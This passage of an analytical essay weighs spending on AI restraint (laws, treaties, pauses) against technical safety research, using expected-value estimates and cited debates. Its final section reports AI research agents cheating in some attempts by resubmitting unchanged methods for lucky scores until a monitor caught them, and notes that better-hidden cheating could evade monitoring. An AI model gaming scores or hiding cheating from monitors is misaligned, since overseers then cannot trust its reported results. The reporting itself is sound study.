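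The table also overstates the agreement's value, because it mixes two estimates of the starting risk. Its figure of 3 points for a law is consistent with a risk of 20%, but its figure of 35 points for the agreement is more than that entire risk. For someone who puts the risk at 50%, the same law would remove about 7 points, and the domestic campaign would have five times the expected gain of the work abroad. For someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects an agreement to last three years, the agreement would remove 7.4 points, and the domestic campaign would have ten times the expected gain.

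### Would a law at home help abroad?

A government that wants to stop a dangerous training run needs a register of chips, trained inspectors and some way of telling what a data centre is doing. An international agreement needs all of these too, so it is linked to domestic law partly for practical reasons.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how much international restraint depends on verification. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses this history to argue against Amodei's idea of an international speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei takes the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles as his model. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI system is training its successor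 looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

A domestic regulator with inspectors inside the companies could develop verification methods before anyone asks Beijing to accept them. Rival governments won't trust each other's inspectors with their secrets, so the regulator does more for an eventual agreement by developing tools that can check a data centre without revealing its secrets than by relying on trusted staff.

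A law might also be a sign of good faith. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They explicitly leave aside slower development, but both kinds of restraint depend on a rival believing a promise.

One method they discuss is "tying hands", in which a government arranges to be penalized if it breaks a promise, for example by making the promise in public. They see two problems with this. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that powerful AI could make a country so strong that penalties which look large today no longer deter it. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to be restrained, wait, and then break its word. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders and their aims change, so even a sincere promise may not bind the next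 administration. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would leave a country unable, or barely able, to break its promise.

A law that slows development largely avoids the power shift problem while it is in force, because the country is delaying the advantage instead of promising never to use it, and a rival can look for evidence of whether the country is delaying now. Voters may also help keep the law in force. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, but people who wanted a law for their own safety would have reason to object if Congress repealed it.

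The type shift problem remains, because a new Congress can repeal the law and a new president can decline to use it. Chinese leaders might reasonably count on American restraint for a few years at most. That could be enough, since Patell and Guest point out that adversaries don't need certainty and that reassurance only has to last until the strategic situation changes. In the stag hunt described earlier, a law would make a difference if China already thought American restraint was almost likely enough to justify joining in.

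Early reactions in China were not encouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei had combined slowing down with restrictions on chips and measures against distillation. One newspaper's response to a company's essay is weak evidence of how Chinese officials would respond to a law. Restrictions that lengthen the American lead give the United States more time to slow down alone, but they also make a slowdown look less like an offer to cooperate. A campaign that asks for both these restrictions and a law to slow development should therefore expect less international cooperation to follow than one that asks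 only for the law.

### What a country gives up by going first

A country that has already slowed AI development has less to offer in negotiations. If the United States slowed down first, China would benefit without agreeing to anything, and American negotiators couldn't offer the same restraint again.

How much the United States loses by slowing first depends on what China believes. If China fears a catastrophe and is certain the United States will slow, then under the stag hunt's payoffs it does best to slow too, and the United States loses little by going first. If China sees no danger, it does best to rush, and the United States has given up a concession it might have traded for something. The New Indian Express describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes this second case, where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. In the model, the laggard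 stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when it has fewer chips.

Congress could keep some bargaining power by writing a law with two levels. Modest limits would apply whatever China did, and stricter ones would take effect only once China adopted equivalent limits.

The loss would have to be large to change the ranking. On the table's figures, the law would have to lower the chance of an agreement by about 4.6 percentage points before the money did as much good abroad. If that chance is between 5% and 10% today, as the lower half of the range in *AI 2040* suggests, the law would have to cut it by about half or more.

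A bigger problem is that opponents cite competition with China to defeat domestic laws, which reduces what the domestic campaign can achieve. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, arguing that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts". He also cited the Chinese model Kimi K3's rise to the top of a coding leaderboard as a reason to avoid excessive regulation.

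Qian doubts that a larger lead would satisfy people who argue this way. Several people in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the worry is partly psychological and draws on facts that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Some prominent researchers have also returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

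The size of the American lead is a fair objection to a unilateral halt of several years, but a poor one to a rule that delays developers by a few weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that safety measures would affect the race too little to matter, given an American advantage in computing power worth one to two years.

Progress with China could also help the domestic campaign by weakening the objection. But for this effect to make the work abroad as valuable as the domestic campaign, it would have to raise the chance of an American law by about 0.3 points, and spending the same money directly on the law raises it by only 0.5. A donor who mainly wants to answer the argument about China would probably do better to pay for good estimates of the lead and get them to undecided legislators.

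### One company first, or the power to stop first

Amodei's September essay proposes starting with what a single company can do. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training practices as well as its finished models. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support, and Amodei calls regulation of every American frontier company "the most effective method of pacing", according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That article objects that heavy rules would protect large companies such as Anthropic from new competitors. Finally, democratic countries would coordinate with authoritarian governments,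 in four levels from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order. Starting with evaluators makes sense because companies can't rely on one another's promises until somebody can check them. But neither of the early steps makes the last one happen, and until it does, the lead limits how much time the early steps can provide.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a domestic law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

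Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would aim for international restraint from the start. Writing for MIRI, they want countries to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Countries could build it before deciding whether to use it. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual halt, but they think people who disagree about a halt should still want to be able to stop. They compare this plan with three other scenarios:

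| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries slow one another by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

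"Lock-in" here means a harmful arrangement that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements of how each scenario would turn out, not how likely anyone is to achieve it. They admit that the Off Switch is difficult to implement and that a halt is not a complete strategy.

Much of the disagreement with Amodei is about how long the safety work will take. Barnett and Scher think it could take decades, in which case a country that can slow down for only seven months would gain very little by doing so alone. On the table's figures, money does more good abroad if the domestic law lowers risk by less than 1.4 points, or by less than 0.7 points if the law also helps an agreement. Someone who expects a year or two of work on advanced models to solve most of the problem should expect the law to lower risk by much more than that.

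Someone unsure who is right can still choose between versions of the law. An American Off Switch would need a chip register, inspections and a legal power to stop a training run, all of which could later become part of an international one. Suppose adding them to a bill makes it harder to pass, so that spending $10 million raises its chance of passing by 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.5. If the stronger law would raise the chance of an international agreement by five points instead of two, the campaign's expected gain would be 0.019 points, slightly more than the 0.0185 points from the weaker bill.

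## How could work on restraint make things worse?

The worked examples so far have mostly left out the harm that a campaign might do. A failed campaign can harden the opposition, but the larger dangers come from succeeding in the wrong way, because people who campaign for a pause may get one that somebody abuses or that ends badly. Setting aside what the effort could have achieved elsewhere, it is worthwhile only if

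added chance of a good regime × its benefit > added chance of a bad regime × its harm

Under the hopeful figures for Project A, the hypothetical long shot, $10 million raises the chance of a good regime by 0.10 percentage points, and that regime would remove 30 points of risk. The expected gain is 0.03 points. Suppose the money also raises the chance of a bad regime by 0.04 points, and that regime would add 50 points of risk. The expected harm is 0.02 points, so the net gain is 0.01 points, a third of the gain before counting harm. Project A is then no better than Project B, the safe choice.

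On these figures, the campaign does as much harm as good if it adds three percentage points to the chance of a bad regime for every five it adds to the chance of a good one. It can therefore do net harm even if it raises the chance of a good regime by more than the chance of a bad one.

The added risk may not be a risk of extinction. If the bad regime gives one government permanent control over everybody else, the donor has to decide how bad that would be compared with an AI catastrophe:

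| A permanent dictatorship is | Expected harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| half as bad | 0.01 pp | 0.02 pp |
| equally bad | 0.02 pp | 0.01 pp |
| twice as bad | 0.04 pp | −0.01 pp |

Some critics of restraint hold the view in the last row, because a permanent dictatorship could include suffering on a vast scale. Carlsmith doesn't rank the two outcomes, but he doubts that anyone can safely ignore the danger of permanent authoritarian rule.

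### Power in too few hands

Carlsmith worries most that work on restraint could concentrate power. The danger is mainly international, because rival states have no neutral regulator that could approve new systems without controlling them. He is most concerned that countries might merge their AI development into a single project, like the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, or that one state might gain overwhelming military power, perhaps through AI, and use it to make everyone else comply.

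Inspection is another source of danger. Governments can find large data centres without watching everybody, but to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms, they would need a surveillance system that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself".

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, the researcher Nora Belrose guessed that a successful global pause would carry a 30–40% chance of tyranny, mainly because she thought it would need something like a global government. She put the risk from technical alignment failure at only 1–2%. On her figures, a successful pause removes at most 2 percentage points of risk and adds at least 30, so campaigning that made a pause more likely would make things worse. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks an agreement would remove about 35 points of misalignment risk, which would make a pause roughly neutral if Belrose is right about tyranny. An opponent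 in the debate replied that the world had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a global dictatorship, which is a good reason to put the chance of tyranny well below 30% for a treaty with inspections.

The calculation should also count only the danger that restraint adds, since AI may concentrate power anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* identifies two forces that already push in that direction: AI replacing human workers, and feedback loops that turn small leads in capability into large ones. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how people inside an AI company could deploy systems secretly loyal to them across the economy and government. If the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 25% without a treaty and 35% with one, the treaty adds 10 percentage points of risk, not 35. A treaty that spread power more widely would not add to this risk.

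*AI 2040* attempts to write such a treaty. All developers would work under the same slowly rising limit and publish their methods. The plan forecasts that, if governments adopt it, about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power in 2035. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, is less confident. The same campaign could lead to either the good regime or the bad one, because a government could adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as a ban on new open-weight models, and leave out the duty to publish.

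### Are chip rules a step towards a police state?

Several critics of *AI 2040* said that tracking the world's AI chips would amount to an Orwellian dystopia. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander compares the proposed rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. Doctors and patients face paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and people who have nothing to do with the drug hardly notice the rules.

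Alexander expects chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few per cent and to make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in the country. He concedes that the plan would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, and that it might require a tax on phones and laptops if production roughly doubled, since somebody could then link enough of them to train a frontier model. But he points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration imposed its own chip rules, including identity checks on chipmakers' customers and those customers' customers. As far as he knows, nobody who attacks the plan as a threat to freedom objected to those rules.

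A critic who advised the American government on chip export controls gives the best reason for doubt by comparing AI chips with uranium. Inspectors can follow uranium to a power station and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so inspectors who want to stop dangerous uses may have to look at all uses. The critic spent months searching for a technical way around this and concluded that there probably isn't one.

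Alexander's comparison applies well to rules about who owns a chip and where it is. It is much less reassuring about rules on what people may compute, and it hardly applies to a ban on publishing algorithms. Campaigning for a register of chips is therefore much less risky than campaigning for governments to police research.

### Letting an authoritarian state get ahead

A slowdown could also favor authoritarian states, which might not regulate their developers when democracies do. An international pause might give those states time to catch up, and an approval process that requires countries to share their methods might help them do so. In the worst case, Carlsmith says, an authoritarian government would gain permanent military and economic dominance. He thinks people who work on AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off.

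The payoffs in the stag hunt described earlier give a rough estimate of this harm. A government can expect a value of 0.5 if it finishes first and 0.2 if its rival does. Each percentage point added to the rival's chance of finishing first therefore does as much harm as 0.3 points of extinction risk. At the 50% risk assumed there, the American law that could delay developers by seven months would remove about 7 points of risk on average. It would have to raise China's chance of finishing first by about 23 points before it did more harm than good.

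For example, using up the whole American lead might raise China's chance of finishing first from 20% to 50%. If officials used the law 40% of the time, the average increase would be 12 percentage points, and the law would keep about half its value. If the US instead halted alone for three years, China would almost certainly finish first, and the extra years would bring no more safety work on the most advanced systems unless China chose to do it.

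Restraint can shift AI development to less cautious people as well as to other countries. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to train models remotely on foreign hardware, and the least cautious researchers to take remote jobs with foreign companies. Something similar can happen within one country if the government enforces a rule loosely, because developers who worry about the risks will obey it and the others will carry on.

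An agreement that froze every country in its present position would avoid most of this harm. A national law can avoid much of it if it binds every developer in the country and delays them by less than the country's lead over others.

### What happens when the pause ends

Belrose's main objection in 2023 was that a pause would make AI more dangerous even if it didn't lead to tyranny, because chips would keep improving while developers waited. The computing power available for a given price had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money after a ten-year pause. Alexander's more recent figure, a 30% fall in price each year, gives about 35 times. People call this stored-up progress an overhang.

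After a three-year pause, cheaper chips alone would let a developer do two to three times as much. If researchers also kept improving algorithms threefold a year, the combined increase would be at least sixtyfold. Without a pause, developers would have made the same gains gradually, with time to notice problems in each model before they built the next.

She also argued that researchers learn about alignment mostly by working with powerful models. Before 2020 they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and in her view they produced little of use. A pause would have confined them to models like GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

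Developers didn't pause, and what followed supports only part of her case. Stronger models did let researchers study things they couldn't have studied in GPT-4, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. But those agents, like the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, are also evidence against her confidence that alignment was going well. She also thought progress would be gradual by default and that a pause was one thing that might disrupt it. But many people now worry about a sudden jump because AI may soon automate AI research, whether or not anyone pauses.

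This invented example shows how a pause could increase risk. Suppose misalignment risk is 20%, and safety researchers can halve it to 10% in the last year before the dangerous system by studying its close predecessors. If a three-year pause comes first, researchers remove 5% of the remaining risk each year by studying older models, but the overhang from the pause then shortens the final year to three months. The risk when the dangerous system arrives is 14.4%, which is 4.4 percentage points higher than without the pause. The pause would break even if the final stage lasted a little over nine months.

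One way to prevent a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a pause ends is to limit the supply of chips or raise the permitted level of capability in steps. Belrose doubted that governments would manage this, because political pressure to lift a pause could rise suddenly.

It would be better to pause later. Under a conditional pause, development continues until tests show that a system has some dangerous ability, then stops until the developer can show that the danger is under control. This puts the extra time at the stage when Bostrom expects safety research to achieve the most. In the example, pausing for one more year in the final stage would cut the risk from 10% to 5% if the research remained equally productive. A conditional rule is also easier to pass because nobody has to give up something they are already doing.

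A conditional pause depends on tests that detect the danger in time and on someone who will enforce the condition. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, which shows how weak enforcement can be when it is left to the company itself, so a legal condition would be much more valuable than a voluntary one.

*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* makes a more sweeping criticism, that advocates of slowing down assume more time will bring more care and wiser decisions but can't explain why. This is a fair complaint about a pause with no plan for safety research, but it is too strong as a general claim, because a developer with another six months can run tests it would otherwise have skipped.

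### A pause that nobody lifts

Some pauses end quickly, as the voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1974 did, but others become permanent. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close every reactor in the country. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), by Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote the Off Switch proposal), uses this example to argue that an AI pause could also last indefinitely. Matthew Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that society would adopt legal restrictions that had no predictable end date and held back advanced AI for more than ten years.

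He writes that this could happen if governments banned advanced AI outright, extended a temporary pause, or set a standard so strict that nobody could meet it. He thinks an extension is likely because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. The overhang would make an extension even more likely, since a pause becomes more frightening to lift the longer it lasts.

Matthew Barnett also argues that a long pause would become harder to enforce over time. He estimated that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, later the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, cost about $1 million in 2023 and might eventually be enough for human-level AI. Even if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, a decade of ordinary progress could bring the price back down. So he thinks a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, and that the damage would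 outlast the pause, much as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

The fear of an indefinite pause and the fear of a police state partly offset each other. If governments can't maintain a pause without a police state, and refuse to build one, the pause will end. That makes an indefinite pause less likely, but it doesn't help if governments choose the police state. Another participant in the 2023 debate replied that governments could instead ban AI research and hardware improvements, which would stop the cost of developing AI from falling. That would avoid some of the policing, but it would also cripple an enormous industry.

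Since 2023, governments have done far less than Barnett thought possible. No American or European AI law can yet halt a training run, and even orders under the proposed FRONTIER Act would lapse unless the government renewed them. The export controls of June 2026 briefly resembled his third route, but officials lifted them within weeks. A government frightened by a real catastrophe might be less willing to lift its restrictions.

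How much harm a permanent pause would do depends on what kind it is. A pause that lasted thirty years longer than necessary would deprive people of benefits in the meantime and add about 3 percentage points of other existential risk, at the 0.1% annual rate used earlier. That added risk is serious, but smaller than the reduction from a pause that had removed most of a 20% misalignment risk. A pause that required a global police state could easily do more harm than good. Expiry dates and a standard that developers could realistically meet would reduce both dangers.

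### Backlash and wasted support

Campaigners can damage their own cause. One participant in the 2023 debate thought mass campaigning would make AI safety so controversial that governments couldn't act on it. They also expected companies to shift from useful safety research, which is technical and hard to explain, to whatever looked good to the public.

American politics hasn't split cleanly along party lines over AI so far, and the FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. But a campaign that pleases Democrats and loses two of the four Republican votes a bill needs in the new Senate has done harm, even if the polls improve.

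A weak or badly designed rule can also use up support that might have produced a better one. Suppose a reporting rule reduces risk by 0.2 points but leads voters to feel that the government has dealt with the problem. If a stronger law would have reduced risk by 3 points, the reporting rule does net harm when it lowers the stronger law's chance of passing by more than about 7 percentage points.

Passing a weak law could block a stronger one. There isn't much sign of this yet, since a stronger federal proposal followed the state disclosure laws. But the FRONTIER Act as introduced included limits on new state rules, so a campaigner who helped to pass that version might have blocked something better.

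### The quality of the pause

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and was married to Anthropic's president, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at more than 10% if developers built it soon. He said that if everyone had shared his views, the world would have paused at once, with limits on larger models, new AI chips and better algorithms. But he was much less sure about the partial pauses that campaigners might actually get.

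He thought an American law against training runs larger than the biggest so far would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first and no international agreement. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next administration was likely to reverse it, officials enforced it unevenly, and chips and algorithms kept improving. He had little confidence in either judgement. His view of the danger was the same in both cases, so whether he thought a pause would help or do harm depended only on its quality.

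This affects how a campaign should spend its money. In the opening example, better drafting that cut the added chance of a bad regime from 0.04 to 0.02 points would double the net gain, from 0.01 to 0.02. To get the same gain by making the good regime more likely, the campaign would have to raise that regime's added chance from 0.10 to about 0.13 points without making the bad one more likely.

Narrower rules are one way to do this. Forethought has proposed an international project that would control only training runs that are both very large and aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build and sell other advanced systems. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race, because they would share in many of the benefits, and the project would control less. The author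 calls the idea a work in progress and admits that somebody might modify a permitted model to do what the rules forbid. A reader also asked where helping with AI research ends and automating it begins, which would be hard to define.

The routes to harm differ in which kinds of restraint they threaten, and in whether they could make success itself a bad thing:

| Harm | Restraint most at risk | Could success do net harm? |
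|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | One international project, or limits imposed by one state | Yes |
| Authoritarian advantage | A national halt much longer than the country's lead | Yes |
| Sudden progress afterwards | An early pause that ends abruptly | Yes |
| A pause that nobody lifts | A worldwide ban with no achievable standard for ending it | Yes, if it needs a police state; otherwise it mostly reduces the benefit |
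| A weak rule that blocks a better one | Laws that override stronger ones | Yes, but the loss is limited |
| Backlash | Any restraint that needs support from several parties | No, but a clumsy campaign can |

Backlash and weak rules do limited damage because they can at most eliminate the existing chance of better restraint. If a law has a 10% chance of passing and would remove 3 points of risk, the worst backlash would lose 0.3 points of expected risk reduction. That is 30 times the gain from spending $10 million on Project B, which is a good reason to avoid a clumsy campaign but not to oppose the law. A global regime that ends in dictatorship could do far more harm than the restraint did good, so anyone who funds work on an international agreement should also pay people to look for ways a government could abuse it.

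## Is the next person or dollar better spent on restraint or on technical safety work?

Even a campaign that does more good than harm is a poor use of effort if the same people or money could do more good in technical safety work. In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that many alignment researchers should switch to "buying time". They thought that about 20% of those researchers were already working on it, and recommended 40–60%.

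Their main reason was that delaying advanced AI by a year gives every researcher another year to work, while a person who spends a year on research adds only their own work.

Their idea of buying time included campaigning for laws, but also talks at AI companies, conferences for researchers from rival laboratories, tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, and papers that test an abstract worry with an experiment. They assumed that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away and that current approaches to alignment would probably fail.

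### The break-even delay

One reader wrote the argument as an inequality. Suppose n years remain before advanced AI arrives, and p equally productive people work on alignment. Somebody who does research the whole time contributes n years of work. Somebody who instead causes a delay of m years gives p researchers m extra years each. Buying time is better if

m × p > n

With 300 researchers and ten years left, the break-even delay is a thirtieth of a year, or about 12 days.

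This may be harder than it sounds, because another reader pointed out that the 300 alignment researchers faced about 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities. On a simple view, someone trying to slow a field 100 times larger would have to be 100 times better at buying time than at research.

These two calculations agree. Suppose C people would finish advanced AI in n years. Somebody who offsets the work of k of them, by persuading them to do something else or by helping to pass a rule that slows everyone, delays AI by about k × n ÷ C years. If that figure replaces m in the inequality, n cancels and leaves

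k > C ÷ p

Here C ÷ p is 30,000 ÷ 300, or 100. Offsetting 100 capability workers for ten years is what produces the 12-day delay.

A law can slow all 30,000 AI engineers at once, while few people could persuade 100 of them to quit. If a law delayed every developer by six months, 300 safety researchers would gain 150 years of work between them, as much as 15 people could do in a decade. If 15 campaigners were certain to win such a law after ten years, they would therefore add as much research time as they spent campaigning. If they raised its chance by only ten percentage points, the expected gain would be 15 years of research, which would justify the time of one and a half people over the decade.

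The simple model leaves out several things that favour buying time. It assumes that all researchers are equally valuable, whereas Larsen and colleagues thought the best might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. Suppose the average researcher achieves five times as much as the median. A median researcher who leaves technical safety work then gives up only a fifth of the average output, so she needs to offset 20 capability workers rather than 100. A researcher who achieves 50 times as much as the median would need to offset 1,000.

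The model also gives equal value to every month of delay. Larsen and colleagues thought that a year of research with capable AI assistants might be worth five to ten years of research in 2022, and under Bostrom's assumed rates of safety progress, late delay is worth even more. If a late month is worth five ordinary ones, the threshold falls from 100 to 20 for someone who can delay the late stage.

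Other omitted considerations favour research. People who build AI have strong reasons to resist a delay, but they might welcome a safety method that cost them nothing. One reader expected that companies would thank someone who gave them a free software package that made a model safe. Slowing the most cautious companies could also let a careless one get ahead. Thomas Larsen, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, considered this the strongest argument against buying time.

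Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that each hour a researcher spends on buying time gains 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. They gave only the result and said they were revising it, so the estimate deserves little weight.

### A larger field or a six-month pause

Others have compared a pause with recruiting more researchers. One commenter on proposals for a six-month pause suggested recruiting about 3,000 of the 30,000 attendees of a leading machine learning conference to work on alignment. He expected this to double the speed of research rather than multiply it by ten.

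One commenter argued that doubling the speed of safety research for five years would add five years of research at the old pace, while a six-month pause would add half a year. The commenter also guessed that the pause would cost a leading company more than 20% of its value by letting rivals catch up, whereas diverting 10–20% of its resources to safety would cost it about 10%. Another reader objected that expanding the safety field tenfold would take an extraordinary effort because it had no standard courses and few teachers.

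The comparison is useful for choosing between two finished projects, but it doesn't show which one the next $10 million would advance further, since persuading 3,000 people to change careers is also hard. The larger field would also make a pause more valuable, because researchers could then do in six months what would have taken a year at the old pace.

If, as estimated, ten times as many researchers would only double the speed of alignment research, then 1% more researchers add about 0.3% more progress. An additional researcher contributes less than a third of the average, so the threshold for preferring delay falls from 100 capability workers to about 30. Someone who is pessimistic about expanding alignment research should therefore be more willing to work on giving existing researchers more time.

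Crowding may affect capability research too. If the effect is equally strong there, removing 1% of the field's workers slows it by only 0.3%, and the threshold returns to 100.

### Staff and money since 2022

Safety organisations have grown a good deal since the original argument. These are estimates of full-time staff, published in 2022 and 2025:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety work | 300 | 600 |
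| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Of which, three groups that campaign for a pause or halt | no estimate | about 35 |

The non-technical share rose from 25% to 45%, which looks like the shift that Larsen and colleagues wanted, but most people in non-technical roles study or advise on policy. Groups classed as advocacy had about 80 staff in 2025, and the 35 people in the last row worked at PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI.

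The estimates are rough because they count people at organisations known for AI safety, which misses academics who do the same work under another name and many groups in China. A member of one university centre said it had about 18 technical staff rather than the ten listed. A staff member at another centre, listed with 25, thought perhaps a quarter of the work there was relevant.

The ratio of capability workers to safety researchers has probably risen slightly. The 2025 estimates imply that technical safety staff had been growing by 21% a year, and one reader guessed that the capabilities field was growing by 30–40%. At that rate, a capabilities field of 30,000 people in 2022 would have grown to between 66,000 and 82,000 by 2025. The threshold for buying time would then rise from 100 capability workers to between 110 and 137.

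By the same arithmetic, if five years remain and 600 people do technical work, 35 campaigners need to cause an expected delay of about three and a half months to match what they could have achieved as average researchers. Raising the chance of a three-year pause by about ten percentage points would be enough. That is a lot for 35 people, since lobbying by a whole industry may have lowered the Waxman-Markey bill's chance of passing by 13 points. If delay late in development is worth five times as much, they would need to raise the chance of a late three-year pause by only two points.

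It is harder to say which kind of work is short of money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that one technical research organisation received commitments of more than $30 million during 2025. The political network Public First spent more than twice as much on the 2026 midterms, but to support stricter rules in general rather than a halt. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) cautions that its figures for the field are often best guesses and that some money may be counted twice, because funders give through one another. Groups campaigning for a halt are clearly shorter of people than technical research is, but work on restraint more broadly may not be short of money.

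### When AI systems do the research

All these calculations count human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of those researchers' work. Two of the three work with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

The experiment covered ten known failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes applying it to a small model, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The agents could build on one another's results but couldn't see the test questions. The evaluator disqualified any method that significantly damaged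 the model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their proposals covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the humans closed 20%.

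The contest was unfair to the humans, who submitted an idea and couldn't improve it afterwards. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. They suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. But starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results, which suggests the agents didn't need much help with the search.

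An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 that Chen and colleagues paid a human researcher. At those prices, $10 million buys about 67,000 hours of human work or 2.5 million hours of agent work. The $4 covers running the agent but not the chips used to train the models, and the ten-thousandth agent would surely add less than the first. Even so, a dollar buys much more of this kind of research than it did in 2022.

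Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what AI companies will need, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training. This is an encouraging sign that each generation of AI could help align the next. But the audit covered the same ten failures, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

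The agents can improve a model only when they have a score to raise, and if a failure is new or rare, nobody has written a test for it. Other failures may appear only when an AI works on something for days, and each experiment then takes too long for the agents to try hundreds of ideas. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

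After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment so severe. It then added tests for the behaviour. The agents can now use those tests to work on the problem, but they couldn't have done so before people discovered it. With a much more powerful system, people might not survive the incident that reveals such a problem.

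Some research goals are also hard to score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) concerns scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems smarter than their supervisors. Chen and colleagues put this among the tasks where success is hard to check, which a misaligned agent could exploit. Their own agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, and a monitor caught them. Agents that made more effort to hide their cheating might be harder to catch.

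Automation changes the case for buying time because AI systems would also use the extra time for safety research. Suppose AI agents come to do as much useful safety research as 60,000 humans. With five years left, a person working on restraint would break even with a safety researcher by delaying AI development by 44 minutes, rather than about three days. But AI systems will speed up capability research too. If it grew in proportion to safety research, the person would still need to offset about 100 workers' worth of capability research. A law, however, can slow the whole industry by some percentage no matter how much of the work AI does. Automation therefore makes a campaign for such a law more valuable, while an ordinary human researcher contributes a smaller share of the total.

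Some technical work has the same multiplier. Writing the first good test for a hidden failure gives thousands of agents something to improve, and finding a reliable way to catch cheating makes all the agents' results more trustworthy. Carlsmith thinks automated labour will be harder to use for restraint, because restraint depends so much on the interests and decisions of people and institutions, though he expects AI to help with parts of it, such as verification. Researchers who now try known methods on known failures should probably be the first to consider moving to restraint or to technical problems that agents can't yet handle.

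### Restraint alone, or both

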